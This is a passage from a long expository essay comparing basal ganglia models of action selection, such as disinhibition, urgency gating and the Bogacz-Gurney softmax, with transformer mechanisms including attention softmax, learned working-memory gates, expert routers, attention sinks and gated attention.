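The results rule out any theory in which output neurons can only reduce their firing. They count much less against the 2001 model, where the subthalamic nucleus (STN) excites the output neurons of every losing channel. In that model, a neuron in the channel for reaching should pause during a reach and fire faster during handling, as many did. Because most channels are losing at any moment, more neurons should also speed up than slow down in a given window, which Falasconi and colleagues found. They did not test the model itself, so the match is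 an inference from its equations.

To test whether the pauses matter, Falasconi and colleagues trained mice to press a lever after a flash of light. On about half the trials, they raised SNr firing just after the flash using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to laser light. The mice pressed later or not at all. In the seven mice whose SNr neurons they also recorded, the longer the extra firing lasted, the longer the delay (R² = 0.89). When a mouse pressed the lever despite the laser, the neurons that normally paused for a press still did so.

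Falasconi and colleagues also found a few pairs of neurons in which an SNr neuron directly inhibited a midbrain neuron, and the midbrain neuron became more active while the SNr neuron paused. But across the wider populations, SNr activity did not start to change detectably earlier than brainstem activity. The researchers suggest that excitation from elsewhere, including the cortex, drives the brainstem neurons and that the pause permits them to respond, as in the original theory.

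*Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra* (Yoshida and Hikosaka, 2025) reports a similar two-way pattern in monkeys, whose SNr neurons fire less to facilitate an eye movement and more to suppress one. When the monkeys saw possible targets one after another, firing fell for desirable targets and rose for undesirable ones. Blocking the excitatory input to the lateral SNr disrupted the monkeys' reaction times and their ability to reject targets. The STN is one source of such input, so the result is consistent with the model. But the pedunculopontine nucleus is another source, and Falasconi and colleagues raised SNr firing through it in some of their mice.

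One recent result is evidence against the disinhibition model. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, tracked mice in three dimensions as they reached. Overall SNr activity rose during the reach. A pause in this activity of only 12.5 milliseconds aborted the movement, while a burst of the same length made it faster. If a pause simply released movement, the effects should have been reversed.

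It is unclear how far this contradicts the lever experiment. Falasconi and colleagues stimulated before the movement began, and for longer, whereas an aborted reach must already have been under way. They also point out that the brainstem contains inhibitory neurons. If SNr neurons silence those, more SNr firing could promote a movement. The sign of the effect may therefore depend on which neurons the SNr cells contact, which a model with one uniform block cannot represent.

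### A small nucleus with many targets

Humphries also argues from neuron counts that signals from the striatum must converge on a small number of SNr neurons and then spread out to a larger number of targets. The mouse SNr has about 12,000 neurons. Humphries estimated the number of target neurons from six experiments in a public brain atlas, in which researchers had injected a fluorescent tracer into the SNr and mapped where it spread. Counting every neuron in each region the tracer reached gives about 154 targets per SNr neuron. Scaling each region's count by the fraction of the region the tracer filled gives about 13. The true figure should lie between the two.

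The bottleneck is even narrower if each output neuron is either on or off, because each then carries only one bit at any moment. Adding a third state, firing above the resting rate, raises the number of possible patterns across 100 neurons from 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) to 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷).

Humphries proposes that each output neuron controls a pattern of inhibition spread over many targets, and that the patterns of different neurons overlap and add. In matrix form,

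Da = f

Here **a** lists the firing rates of the *b* output neurons, and **f** lists the inhibition that arrives at each of the *n* target neurons. **D** is an *n* × *b* table of connection strengths, which are zero or negative because the connections inhibit. Each column of **D** is one output neuron's pattern of connections, and that neuron's firing rate sets the pattern's weight. Mathematicians call such patterns basis functions, and a weighted sum of a few of them can produce many different shapes.

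Humphries illustrates this with eye movements, treating part of the superior colliculus as a grid of 20 × 20 neurons, each standing for one direction of gaze. A selector with one output neuron per direction would need 400, but Humphries uses 40, one for each row and one for each column. If each output neuron has a resting rate of 1 and every connection has a weight of −1, each position on the grid receives −1 from its row and −1 from its column, for a total of −2. Pausing the output neurons for row 5 and column 8 releases the position where they meet, which then receives 0. The other positions in that row or column receive −1, and the rest still receive −2.

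Suppose a second target lights up in row 12 of the same column. The pause has also reduced inhibition there from −2 to −1, so the eyes might be pulled toward both places. If the neuron for row 12 doubles its firing, it restores the inhibition to −2.

This is still selection by disinhibition, since the chosen target is released when its inhibition disappears, but actions now share output neurons instead of each having its own. Unless the rows of **D** have equal sums, equal firing in the output nuclei will also inhibit some targets more than others, so some actions may be easier to start even at rest.

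The severity of the bottleneck depends on what the basal ganglia have to communicate. Choosing one of a thousand ready-made actions takes only about 10 bits, which 12,000 on/off neurons could easily encode. The problem becomes severe if the output also has to shape the movement, as Ruan and Yin's results suggest it does. Humphries cites another study in which single SNr neurons continuously tracked the position of a mouse's head, some from side to side and others up and down, a signal with no obvious use in selecting actions.

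The proposal has had little direct testing. It predicts that an output neuron should fire almost identically each time an animal repeats an action that depends on the basal ganglia, because in general only one **a** produces a given **f**. Humphries knows of no convincing data either way. Stimulating all the SNr's connections at once can't distinguish the two accounts, since more inhibition stops movement under both. Experimenters would have to stimulate separate groups of SNr connections and see whether each produced a different state downstream. Humphries also leaves open whether the patterns select actions or adjust them.

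### Two pathways active together

The 1989 account treated the direct pathway as an accelerator and the indirect pathway as a brake. Stimulation experiments support this. The review *Striatal direct and indirect pathways control decision-making behavior* reports that activating direct-pathway neurons with light promotes movement, while activating indirect-pathway neurons inhibits it. But stimulating a whole population forces it into a state it may never reach by itself. In 2013 Cui and colleagues measured the natural activity of each population in mice working for a reward and found that both became active together. According to *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, this joint activity typically began up to 500 milliseconds before the movement and was greater when the animal moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

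One explanation for why both pathways are active when a movement starts is that they deal with different actions, with the direct pathway releasing the chosen action while the indirect pathway holds back its rivals. This would also explain why animals move too much when researchers destroy indirect-pathway neurons. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections* favours the view that both populations respond to the same action. Single cortical fibres contact neurons of both kinds, so a plan to act should excite both. The balance between them would then reflect the reasons for and against that action in the present circumstances.

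The 2001 model also predicts joint activation. Its equations send the same cortical input to the D1 and D2 neurons of a channel, so a strong input activates both. The finding of Cui and colleagues therefore counts against the accelerator-and-brake model, but hardly against the 2001 model, which regrouped the same wiring into selection and control.

The activity of the two pathways can differ partway through an action. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors*, a historical review, describes mice that had learned to press a lever four times in a quick burst. Neurons in both pathways marked the start and end of the burst, but in between, some direct-pathway neurons stayed active while some indirect-pathway neurons fell below their usual level. Measurements taken only at the onset of movement would miss this difference.

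Joseph Paton's group in Lisbon studied animals that had to keep still. Cruz, Guiomar and colleagues (2022), in *Action suppression reveals opponent parallel control via striatal circuits*, trained mice to judge the interval between two tones. The reward was on one side of the box if the interval was shorter than 1.5 seconds and on the other if it was longer. The mouse had to stay put until the second tone, which could come as late as 2.4 seconds after the first. Once 1.5 seconds had passed without a second tone, the mouse could already know where the reward would be, and it was increasingly tempted to go there.

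Both pathways in the dorsolateral striatum were active while the mice moved, as Cui and colleagues had found. While the mice held still, indirect-pathway activity was higher overall than direct-pathway activity and kept climbing during the wait. Inhibiting indirect-pathway neurons with light made the mice break away early more often. Inhibiting direct-pathway neurons in the same region slowed movement but did not stop the mice from wanting to go.

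The urge had to come from somewhere else. The group built a learning model in which parallel circuits could acquire different functions, and it predicted that the source was another part of the striatum, the dorsomedial region. They inhibited direct-pathway neurons there and found that these neurons did promote movement to the opposite side. Because the prediction came before the experiment, the result is more convincing than if they had fitted the model afterwards.

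*Scientists discover how the brain keeps the urge to act in check* (Champalimaud Foundation, 2022) contrasts its findings with the usual, more centralised view of the basal ganglia. Paton describes several circuits constantly competing over what to do next. One region of the striatum pushes toward an action and another pushes against it, which looks much like additive competition. This is not yet proof, because the recordings and manipulations were in the striatum, and both circuits could still send their signals to a shared selector downstream. If they do, the opposing signals help determine the salience of a single action.

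Other experiments suggest that the indirect pathway probably doesn't follow a single rule. In *Striatal indirect pathway mediates exploration via collicular competition* (2021), Lee and Sabatini activated indirect-pathway neurons on one side of the brain in mice that could lick to the left or the right. Licking toward the opposite side decreased, and licking toward the same side increased. They attribute this promotion of one action by suppression of the other to competition in the superior colliculus, which lies downstream of the basal ganglia. Some of the selection therefore seems to happen after the output nuclei have sent their signals.

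The strength of the opposition also varies. Bolkan, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Opponent Control of Behavior by Dorsomedial Striatal Pathways Depends on Task Demands*, found strong opposite effects of the two pathways only when the task was cognitively demanding enough. Even within one task, the pathways' contribution changed as the mouse moved between internal states, which the researchers inferred from its pattern of choices. A study that finds no opposition in an easy task might therefore find it in a harder one.

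Two proposed revisions keep the pathways but add to them. Li and Jin recorded from mice that chose between two actions by timing an interval, and found that the balance between two opposed groups of SNr neurons predicted which action the mouse took. They propose a "Triple-control" model to replace both the go/no-go and the co-activation accounts. Graybiel (2025), in *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, describes evidence for a second pair of direct and indirect pathways, which runs parallel to the familiar pair and starts in the striosomes, small patches scattered through the striatum. Graybiel's working hypothesis is that the second pair strengthens or restrains the first when its two sides fall out of balance.

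### Choosing with the output silenced

If the basal ganglia select actions, silencing their output should severely impair selection. Desmurget and Turner (2010) tested this in two monkeys in *Motor sequences and the basal ganglia*. The monkeys moved a joystick to a target and back, four times in a row. The four targets appeared either in random order or in a fixed order that the monkeys had practised for more than six months. They knew the fixed order well enough to begin about half of the later movements before the target appeared.

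The researchers then injected muscimol, the drug that had released orienting and biting in rats, into the part of the GPi that serves movement. They made 19 injections at 14 sites. The monkeys moved more slowly, tended to stop short of the target and made more errors, and these problems were the same in both conditions. They still ran through the learned sequence without stopping. They started 70% of the later movements too early to be reacting to the target, compared with 78% before the injection, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a random trial began like the practised sequence, they still sometimes carried on with the practised one by mistake.

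The monkeys still knew where to go and mostly went there, but they moved slowly and stopped slightly short. Surgery on people with Parkinson's disease provides similar evidence. Obeso and colleagues (2009) studied a man in whom surgical lesions of the left STN and left globus pallidus had interrupted the motor circuit on that side. Desmurget and Turner cite this study among evidence that such operations do little harm to movement and can even improve some aspects of movement sequences.

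These results are awkward for the disinhibition model in two ways. First, selection survived. Second, the model implies that silencing the GPi should release everything and cause unwanted movement, as in the rats, but the monkeys' movements became smaller and slower. A defender could answer that movements released together would interfere with each other, much as leaking actions pushed the high-dopamine robot off course. That is possible, but nobody would have predicted short, slow reaches from the model alone.

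The injection experiments have limits. The injections reached only part of the GPi, and did not reach the SNr or the circuits for thought and emotion. The task also cued each target, so the monkeys had little to decide. In other studies, inactivating the striatum itself disrupted learned sequences, which Desmurget and Turner attribute to disturbed activity in the cortex.

*The globus pallidus pars interna in goal oriented and routine behaviors* reports a later experiment in which two monkeys did have to choose between targets. The two targets in each pair differed in how often they led to a reward, and some pairs were familiar while others were new. With muscimol in the GPi on both sides of the brain, the monkeys chose between familiar targets as well as before, though more slowly, but they could not learn which target in a new pair was better.

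The basal ganglia may therefore be needed to acquire a preference but not to act on an old one. A simulation reproduced this result only when the options competed within the cortex and cortical connections strengthened with use. The cortex could then come to make, by mutual inhibition, a choice that had first depended on the loop through the basal ganglia.

### Urgency, and a competition in the cortex

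The basal ganglia may set how soon an animal commits to a target rather than choose the target. Thura and Cisek argued for this in 2017 after recording from monkeys. *Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions* (Thura, Cabana and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to 736 neurons in three areas of cortex and both parts of the globus pallidus.

The monkeys watched 15 tokens jump one by one, every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to one of two targets. They had to reach for the target that would end up with the most tokens, and they could guess at any time. After a guess, the remaining tokens jumped every 150 milliseconds in slow blocks and every 50 in fast ones. Guessing with ten tokens left saved half a second in a slow block and a second and a half in a fast one. Waiting improved the odds of a correct guess, but guessing early left more time for further trials.

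Because the tokens are countable, the researchers knew the odds at every moment. If each token is equally likely to go either way, the right-hand target has a 60.5% chance of winning after a first jump to the right, and an 80.6% chance if the first three jumps all go right.

Their urgency-gating model multiplies the evidence for each target by an urgency signal that grows during the trial, and the animal commits when the product reaches a threshold:

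evidenceᵢ × urgency ≥ threshold

In this example, evidence is the chance of winning minus one half, and the monkey commits when evidence multiplied by urgency reaches 0.3. With urgency at 1, one token gives 0.105, so the monkey waits, and three tokens give 0.306, so it commits. With urgency at 3, the first token already gives 0.315. The threshold and urgency values are illustrative, and urgency stays fixed in each case to keep the arithmetic simple. Urgency multiplies the evidence for every option equally, so it can't favour one, but it can still change the result because a hurried monkey may commit to the right just before the tokens start going left.

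Thura and colleagues then looked for the main patterns of activity shared across the neurons. The four largest explained about 80% of the variation. One marked the shift from deliberating to moving, and another followed the evidence and then the choice. The other two reflected urgency, one differing between fast and slow blocks and the other growing during the trial. During deliberation, activity in the prefrontal cortex followed the evidence almost exclusively, activity in the premotor cortex followed both evidence and urgency, and activity in the globus pallidus followed mainly urgency.

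While the monkey was deciding, the pallidum carried mostly information about how urgent the decision was. A selector that compared the two targets should have carried information about both during that time. Only 107 of the 736 neurons were pallidal, but the main patterns stayed the same when the researchers used equal numbers from each region.

This fits Cisek's earlier affordance competition hypothesis, where an affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer. According to the hypothesis, the brain prepares several available actions at once, in the same cortical areas that would guide them, and these actions compete until one wins. Other regions bias the competition, so in the terms used earlier, this is mutual inhibition with outside influence. *Turning decisions into actions*, a commentary on the 2022 study, describes the competition in premotor and motor cortex as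 weak at first, so that several candidate actions can coexist, and becoming winner-take-all as the urgency signal grows.

Timing offers limited support. *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* reports that in monkeys choosing a movement from a visual cue, signals about the chosen action appeared in the globus pallidus about 30 milliseconds later than in the cortex. But in the 2001 model, too, the cortex supplies the bids before the output nuclei respond, and a small lead in the cortex could become decisive only after signals have travelled round the loop.

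The urgency account explains the slow monkeys well. Carland, Thura and Cisek (2019), in *The Urge to Decide and Act*, propose that one signal from the basal ganglia sets both how readily an animal commits to an action and how vigorously it performs it. Losing that signal should slow movements but leave choices intact. The account could also explain the slowness of Parkinson's disease. It doesn't explain as well why the monkeys that could no longer learn new preferences had that deficit, unless the basal ganglia do more than control urgency.

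### Replies from the model's side

Humphries and Gurney have defended the 2001 model by arguing that it was meant to be useful. That is a fair standard for a model with a handful of equations, and the model has done well by it. Other groups have built on it, tested it in robots and used it to run a simulated brain. But a model can be useful to engineers and still describe the animal incorrectly, so this defense supports the model's usefulness more than its accuracy.

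Another reply is that the circuit can control both selection and vigour. *Identifying control ensembles for information processing within the cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic circuit* acknowledges the evidence for vigour, including that stimulating the two pathways speeds up or slows down movement. It argues that both roles can result from how the pathways control information flowing through the circuit. The low-dopamine robot is a simple example of this. It moved slowly because the output nuclei only partly released the action they had selected.

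Distributed selection is also compatible with the theory, since Redgrave and colleagues argued for a central selector mainly for choices between widely separated systems, such as feeding and fleeing. The monkeys in these experiments only chose whether to reach left or right with one arm. Neighbouring neurons in the same areas of cortex prepare both reaches, so a few short inhibitory links would be enough to choose between them. The evidence for cortical competition therefore comes from the kind of choice where the case for a central selector was already weakest.

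This reply creates two problems for the model. Redgrave and colleagues also suggested that copies of one circuit could make the selections at every level. If the cortex alone selects a reach, that suggestion is wrong for at least one level. And if the model applies only to choices that laboratories seldom study, it becomes hard to refute.

### What the model can still be compared with

The resting block and its removal are the best-supported parts of the disinhibition model. Basal ganglia output neurons fire constantly, their targets become active when that firing pauses, and extra firing delays an action. However, the block may be stronger for some actions than for others, and brief pauses had the opposite effect in Ruan and Yin's work. A transformer component that suppresses an output by default and stops to let it through would still resemble a real mechanism in the basal ganglia.

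The idea that losing actions stay blocked has gained support. Single SNr neurons fire faster during movements other than the one they pause for, and the monkeys' SNr neurons fire faster for targets the animals reject. The idea that releasing an action is different from driving it has also gained support, because the excitation seems to come from elsewhere.

Many striatal neurons converge on a small output nucleus, but it is less certain that this convergence is evidence of a single selector. The circuits Paton's group found could compete before they reach the nucleus, and Lee and Sabatini's circuits compete after it.

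Three ideas should not be treated as facts about brains: that output neurons are on/off switches with one action each, that the direct pathway means go and the indirect pathway means stop, and that the basal ganglia alone make the choice. This affects how to interpret a negative result. A transformer that resolves a conflict by adding opposing pushes differs from the 2001 model, but it may not differ much from how a monkey's cortex, or two regions of a mouse's striatum, resolve conflicts.

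## Softmax, attention gates and expert routers as selectors

Transformers mostly combine signals by adding them, but parts of their design make options compete. A softmax divides a fixed total of 1 among its options, so one option's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Researchers who model the basal ganglia derived the same function by asking how an animal should decide when its evidence is noisy.

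### A softmax in the basal ganglia

In *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, Bogacz and Gurney (2007) consider an animal that watches drifting dots and has to look in the direction of their overall motion. The signal is unreliable at any one moment, so neurons in the cortex appear to add it up over time. Waiting longer makes the choice more accurate but slower. A statistical procedure called the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test keeps computing the probability that each option is correct, and stops when one of these probabilities crosses a threshold. When errors are rare, this takes close to the shortest possible time for a given accuracy.

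If all the options start out equally likely, Bayes's theorem gives option *i* the probability exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ). Here yᵢ is the salience of the option, meaning the evidence collected for it so far multiplied by a constant. This expression is a softmax. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, and a firing rate is never negative, so Bogacz and Gurney reverse the sign. They propose that each channel of the output nuclei carries

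outputᵢ = −yᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(yₖ) = −ln softmax(y)ᵢ

For three actions with saliences of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 11.11, whose logarithm is 2.41.

| Action | Salience | Output | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.41 | 0.09 |

The best-supported action has the lowest output, and the circuit releases an action when its output falls below a threshold, as in disinhibition. If the animal needed to be 95% sure, the output would have to fall below 0.05, so the animal would keep watching.

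If a fourth action arrives with a salience of 2, the output for action 1 rises from 0.41 to 0.92 and its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.40, although its own salience has not changed. The logarithm is the same for every channel and grows with each action's salience, like the STN's diffuse excitation in the 2001 model. The −yᵢ term corresponds to the striatum's focused inhibition.

The formula holds exactly only if the firing rate of STN neurons grows exponentially with their input, while the loop with the GPe supplies the logarithm. An exponential response is unusual for neurons, but Bogacz and Gurney found that exponential curves fit recordings of STN neurons from two earlier studies well. This supports the formula because they had not used those recordings to derive it, although the recordings came from neurons driven by injected current, not from animals making decisions.

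In simulations with ten options and a 1% error rate, a race model took 676 milliseconds to decide, and a model with mutual inhibition took 628. A basal ganglia version with a simplified GPe took 607 milliseconds at its default settings and 545 after tuning.

The formula describes an idealised circuit in which raising every salience by the same amount changes no output, because the increase cancels out. The 2001 model behaves differently. Prescott and colleagues' robot, which used the extended version of that model, broke down when they added 0.4 to every salience. The idealised circuit matches softmax exactly, but it is less certain that real basal ganglia do.

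### What the match leaves out

Softmax can also be written as a set of gates. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) uses the identity

softmax(z)ᵢ = σ(zᵢ − ln Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(zₖ))

where σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each option passes through a gate whose threshold depends on its rivals. For action 1 above, the rivals set a threshold of 1.31, the salience exceeds it by 0.69, and the gate opens to 0.67. Softmax therefore has two properties of a central selector: it takes in all the bids and compares them on one scale.

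At the end of a transformer, however, softmax doesn't change how the tokens rank. It subtracts the same quantity from every logit before taking exponentials, so the token with the highest logit also gets the highest probability. The final softmax only converts the result of an additive competition into probabilities.

The two systems also differ when no option has much support. With three actions and no evidence for any of them, the basal ganglia formula gives each an output of ln 3, or about 1.10, which is far above the threshold, so every action stays blocked and the animal waits. A softmax gives each option a probability of one third, and the language model produces a token anyway. The formulas are the same, but only the basal ganglia version has a threshold that allows it to select nothing.

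The options also differ, since Bogacz and Gurney's channels stand for actions and the final softmax compares tokens. Suppose an AI agent could either finish a task quickly or stop to ask for permission. Neither course has its own logit, but each would raise the logits of many tokens, and some of those tokens, such as "I", could begin either. A competition between goals would have to happen earlier in the model, if it happens at all.

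Transformers do use softmax earlier, inside every attention head. At each token position, a head computes a query, which represents what to look for, and compares it with a key at every position so far. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, so the positions compete to be read. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors, which hold the content to be read.

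Losing positions still contribute to that sum. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the distortion measure from the robot experiments is 0.67, which is far from clean selection. Training can reduce the distortion by moving the scores further apart. Scores of 6, 3 and 0 give the top position a weight of 0.95 and a distortion of 0.10. A head can therefore select almost cleanly, but its design does not require this.

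### Gates for working memory

Neuroscientists have proposed that the basal ganglia also select what to keep in mind. Working memory, which holds information for immediate use, must protect its contents from distraction but replace them quickly when something important arrives. O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making working memory work*, modelled the prefrontal cortex as holding this information and the basal ganglia as controlling when it changes.

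In this kind of model, separate clusters of prefrontal neurons, called stripes, act as memory addresses. A stripe keeps its contents while the basal ganglia inhibit the part of the thalamus connected to that stripe. When the striatum interrupts that inhibition, the gate opens and the stripe stores a new item. This is the same disinhibition mechanism that releases movements, but here it updates memory. The model learns when to open its gates, so it doesn't need an inner supervisor to decide what is worth remembering. Later models added output gates, which control which stored items influence the response.

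A gate of this kind comes closer to choosing between goals than a softmax over tokens does. According to the *Basal Ganglia* chapter of the online textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, gating through the thalamus locks goals into the prefrontal cortex, where they stay active. A single selection could then guide many movements. It is unsettled whether the softmax formula also describes this kind of selection, and Bogacz and Gurney left the question for later work.

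### A small transformer that learned to gate

Transformers have no built-in gates for working memory. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer would develop such gates if it learned a task that calls for them. Michael Frank, a co-author, had helped develop the brain model of gating.

They adapted a test of human working memory, the reference-back task, into text. The model must track two registers, each holding one symbol. Every sequence contains ten items, and each item gives an instruction (store or ignore), a register and a symbol. The model must answer "same" if the symbol matches the one in that register and "different" if not. If the instruction was to store, the new symbol then replaces the old one.

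Suppose register 0 holds symbol 4 and register 1 holds symbol 3. The correct answer to "store, register 0, symbol 5" is "different", and register 0 then holds symbol 5. The correct answer to "ignore, register 1, symbol 4" is also "different", but register 1 keeps symbol 3. If register 0 and symbol 5 come up again, the answer is "same". Always answering "different" would be right about 66% of the time. The best shortcut the researchers tried, answering "same" if the sequence had ever stored that symbol in that register, was right 80% of the time.

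Their transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and no MLPs. The researchers trained it on 100,000 sequences for 60 epochs. They chose a model that answered every test question correctly and examined how it did so.

The first layer gathers each item's instruction, register and symbol into a single position. The second layer then puts about 70% of its attention on the item last stored in the relevant register. Traylor and colleagues interpret the second layer's keys as input gates, since a key determines whether later positions can find an item and under which register. They interpret its queries as output gates, since a query determines which of those items the model reads. The second layer gives 86.8% of its attention to items marked "store" and 0.4% to items marked "ignore".

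To test this, they used path-patching. They ran the model on a sequence and on a copy with one token changed. Then they inserted one internal signal from the altered run into the original run and let the model finish. If the answer changed to the one that fit the altered sequence, that signal was responsible.

Changing "store" to "ignore" and transferring only that item's keys moved attention away from the item in every test case. Changing the register of the stored item had the same effect. Changing the register in the question and transferring only the query moved attention to the item last stored in the other register, and the answer changed to match. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored item, so the output gate could not retrieve an item once its key had closed the input gate.

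These results are stronger evidence than an ablation that only damages performance. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) recounts a warning from Jonas and Kording, who applied neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor from early home computers. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not other games, yet those transistors only carried out general operations that the game happened to use. Traylor and colleagues predicted where attention would go and which answer would follow, and a misleading result like the *Donkey Kong* one would be unlikely to match both predictions.

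They then trained 20 new models that differed only in their random starting weights. Five reached 100% accuracy, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%. Three of the five perfect models were also passing both path-patching tests every time before they were halfway through training. Many of the imperfect models failed these tests, with scores as low as 49%. In many runs, the task error dropped suddenly just as the patching scores rose, which suggests that the model learned part of the gating mechanism at that point.

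### How much a four-head model can show

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce working-memory gates in a transformer. But good performance doesn't prove that a model has them, since some models answered at least 94% of the questions correctly and still failed the patching tests. Those models presumably relied on a less reliable strategy. A large language model that keeps track of instructions well might have gates like these, a collection of shortcuts, or both.

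These findings may not generalize. The researchers chose a task that rewards gating, and ordinary text rarely states what to store and what to ignore. They did not test their models with more registers or unfamiliar symbols. In a similar task with one register, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that transformers did well on familiar kinds of sequence but had trouble with others. Large models also have MLPs and far more heads, which give them other ways to solve the same problem.

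The transformer's gates resemble the brain's much more in what they do than in how they work. In O'Reilly and Frank's model, a closed gate keeps an item out of memory. In the transformer, an ignored item stays in the text, where another head could still attend to it. The item gets little attention because its key matches the query poorly, not because anything inhibits it. The model has learned to select by address, but it has no constant inhibition for a signal to remove.

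No follow-up seems to have repeated the patching tests in a large language model. One could give the model an instruction, cancel it later in the text, and see whether transferring only the keys restores the instruction. This would provide more direct evidence about competing goals than the symbol task does.

### Expert routers

Traylor and colleagues' model had to learn its gates, but engineers build a selector into many large models from the start. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an MLP sublayer with several MLPs, called experts, and a small network called a router. For each token, the router computes a score for every expert. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds their outputs, weighted by score. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two. A softmax over the top two scores gives those experts weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

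Routers exclude unselected experts more completely than any other mechanism in a transformer excludes its losing options. An expert that isn't chosen contributes exactly zero, so it can't distort the result. This default inactivity looks a little like the basal ganglia's inhibition at rest, although an unselected expert is inactive because it isn't run, not because a signal suppresses it.

The larger difference is that the selector in the basal ganglia model compares command systems that are already active, while a router scores the experts from the token's vector before any of them has processed the token. In the usual design, the router also has to pick a fixed number of experts, so it can't choose none when all the scores are low or when two are close. Engineers usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that no expert goes unused, whereas an animal that divided its time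 evenly between feeding and fleeing would be unlikely to survive for long.

A different objection, from Seol, is that experts are structurally identical, so routing divides up a model's capacity without giving it different kinds of parts. Seol proposes adding a separate gate modelled on the basal ganglia. This is one independent researcher's argument, not an experimental finding. The point about identical experts is also weaker than it looks, because the channels in the 2001 model are identical copies too. They stand for different actions because they connect to different systems.

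Experts would count as competing actions if they represented different courses of action, but nothing in the design makes them do so. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router, which chooses again for every token. To keep an agent on one goal for a whole paragraph, many routers would have to keep making compatible choices. Something else in the residual stream would probably have to carry the goal and influence all the routers, and it would be a more interesting place to look for a selector than the routers themselves.

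### Heads that rest on the first token

A router can switch an expert off, but an ordinary attention head has no equivalent mechanism. Its attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token closely matches its query. Many heads then put most of their weight on a single position, usually the first token, and researchers call this position an attention sink. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head outputs almost nothing.

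Suppose a head has three ordinary positions that each score 0 and a sink that scores 5. The sink takes 98% of the weight. If something relevant raises one position's score to 9, that position takes 98% and the head becomes active. Researchers have seen this in real models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B, first reported by Barbero and colleagues, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. Guo and colleagues found a head in Meta's Llama 2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on ordinary prose.

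Ran-Milo proved that some tasks force a transformer to use an attention sink. In the task studied, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Without a sink, it could output zero only by making the values of ordinary tokens close to zero. But it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger, so at other tokens it must put its attention weight on a sink that adds almost nothing to the output.

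The theorem shows that a single-layer model that does the task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, it guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) similarly concludes that a head that copies earlier tokens can switch fully off only through a sink. Ran-Milo also showed that a kind of attention whose weights don't have to add up to 1 can solve the trigger task without a sink, so the need for one comes from softmax.

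Only some attention sinks turn a head off. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size, so a head that attended to them did almost nothing. Others had value vectors of ordinary size and sent the same information to many positions. The attention patterns looked alike, but setting the value vectors to zero made little difference for the first kind and disrupted the model for the second. Language models may have both kinds too, so anyone who claims that a head is off should check what it outputs as well as where it attends.

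### Giving heads an off switch

Engineers can give a head a way to do nothing directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss models add a learned constant to the total that softmax divides by. This acts as an extra position with a value of zero, so any weight that it takes disappears from the output. Another method is gated attention, introduced in its current form by Qiu and colleagues in 2025. It multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, computed from the current token:

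gated output = σ(gate score) × Σⱼ weightⱼ × valueⱼ

In *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, Wang (2026) trained matching models with and without such additions. In an ordinary model with 124 million parameters, 6.0% of all attention went to the first token, whose value vector was less than half the usual size. When Wang added the extra position, that attention moved there from the first token, whose share fell to 0.5% and whose value vector returned to normal size. In gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model, between 34% and 48% of attention goes to no token.

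Language-model sinks largely disappear when heads have another way to do nothing, which is good evidence that many of them serve as off switches. Wang cites similar findings for gates that depend on the current token, including one from a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Sun and colleagues (2026). A gate that depended only on the content of each value vector did not have this effect in Wang's test, where 7.1% of attention still went to the first token. Such a gate filters what a head reads, but whether the head should read nothing depends on the current token.

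Filtering and switching off can both keep unwanted signals out of the result. Wang tested this by adding irrelevant content to the smallest value vectors in each head. At a moderate dose, the ordinary model's prediction error rose by 0.110 nats (a standard unit of error for language models). With the extra position, it rose by only 0.021 because the heads read less of the corrupted material. A model that filtered by the size of each value vector read more of this material than the ordinary model, but its error rose by only 0.042. At a higher dose, the same filter did worse than no filter because the corrupted vectors were now large enough to pass.

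Gated attention resembles the robot's controller, which multiplied each motor command by a release value. But the robot's release values depended on one another, so releasing one action usually meant blocking the rest. Opening one attention gate doesn't close another, so all of them can be open or closed at once. Wang's filtering gates also began training about 98% open, so any blocking had to be learned.

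Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, treat heads as experts that sinks and gates turn on or off. They acknowledge that these switches are hard to measure. Punctuation marks can also act as sinks. DeepSeek-V4 has an extra position like the one in gpt-oss, yet the first token still receives substantial attention. Whether a head is active may therefore depend on several gates at once.

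### Is a resting head an inhibited one?

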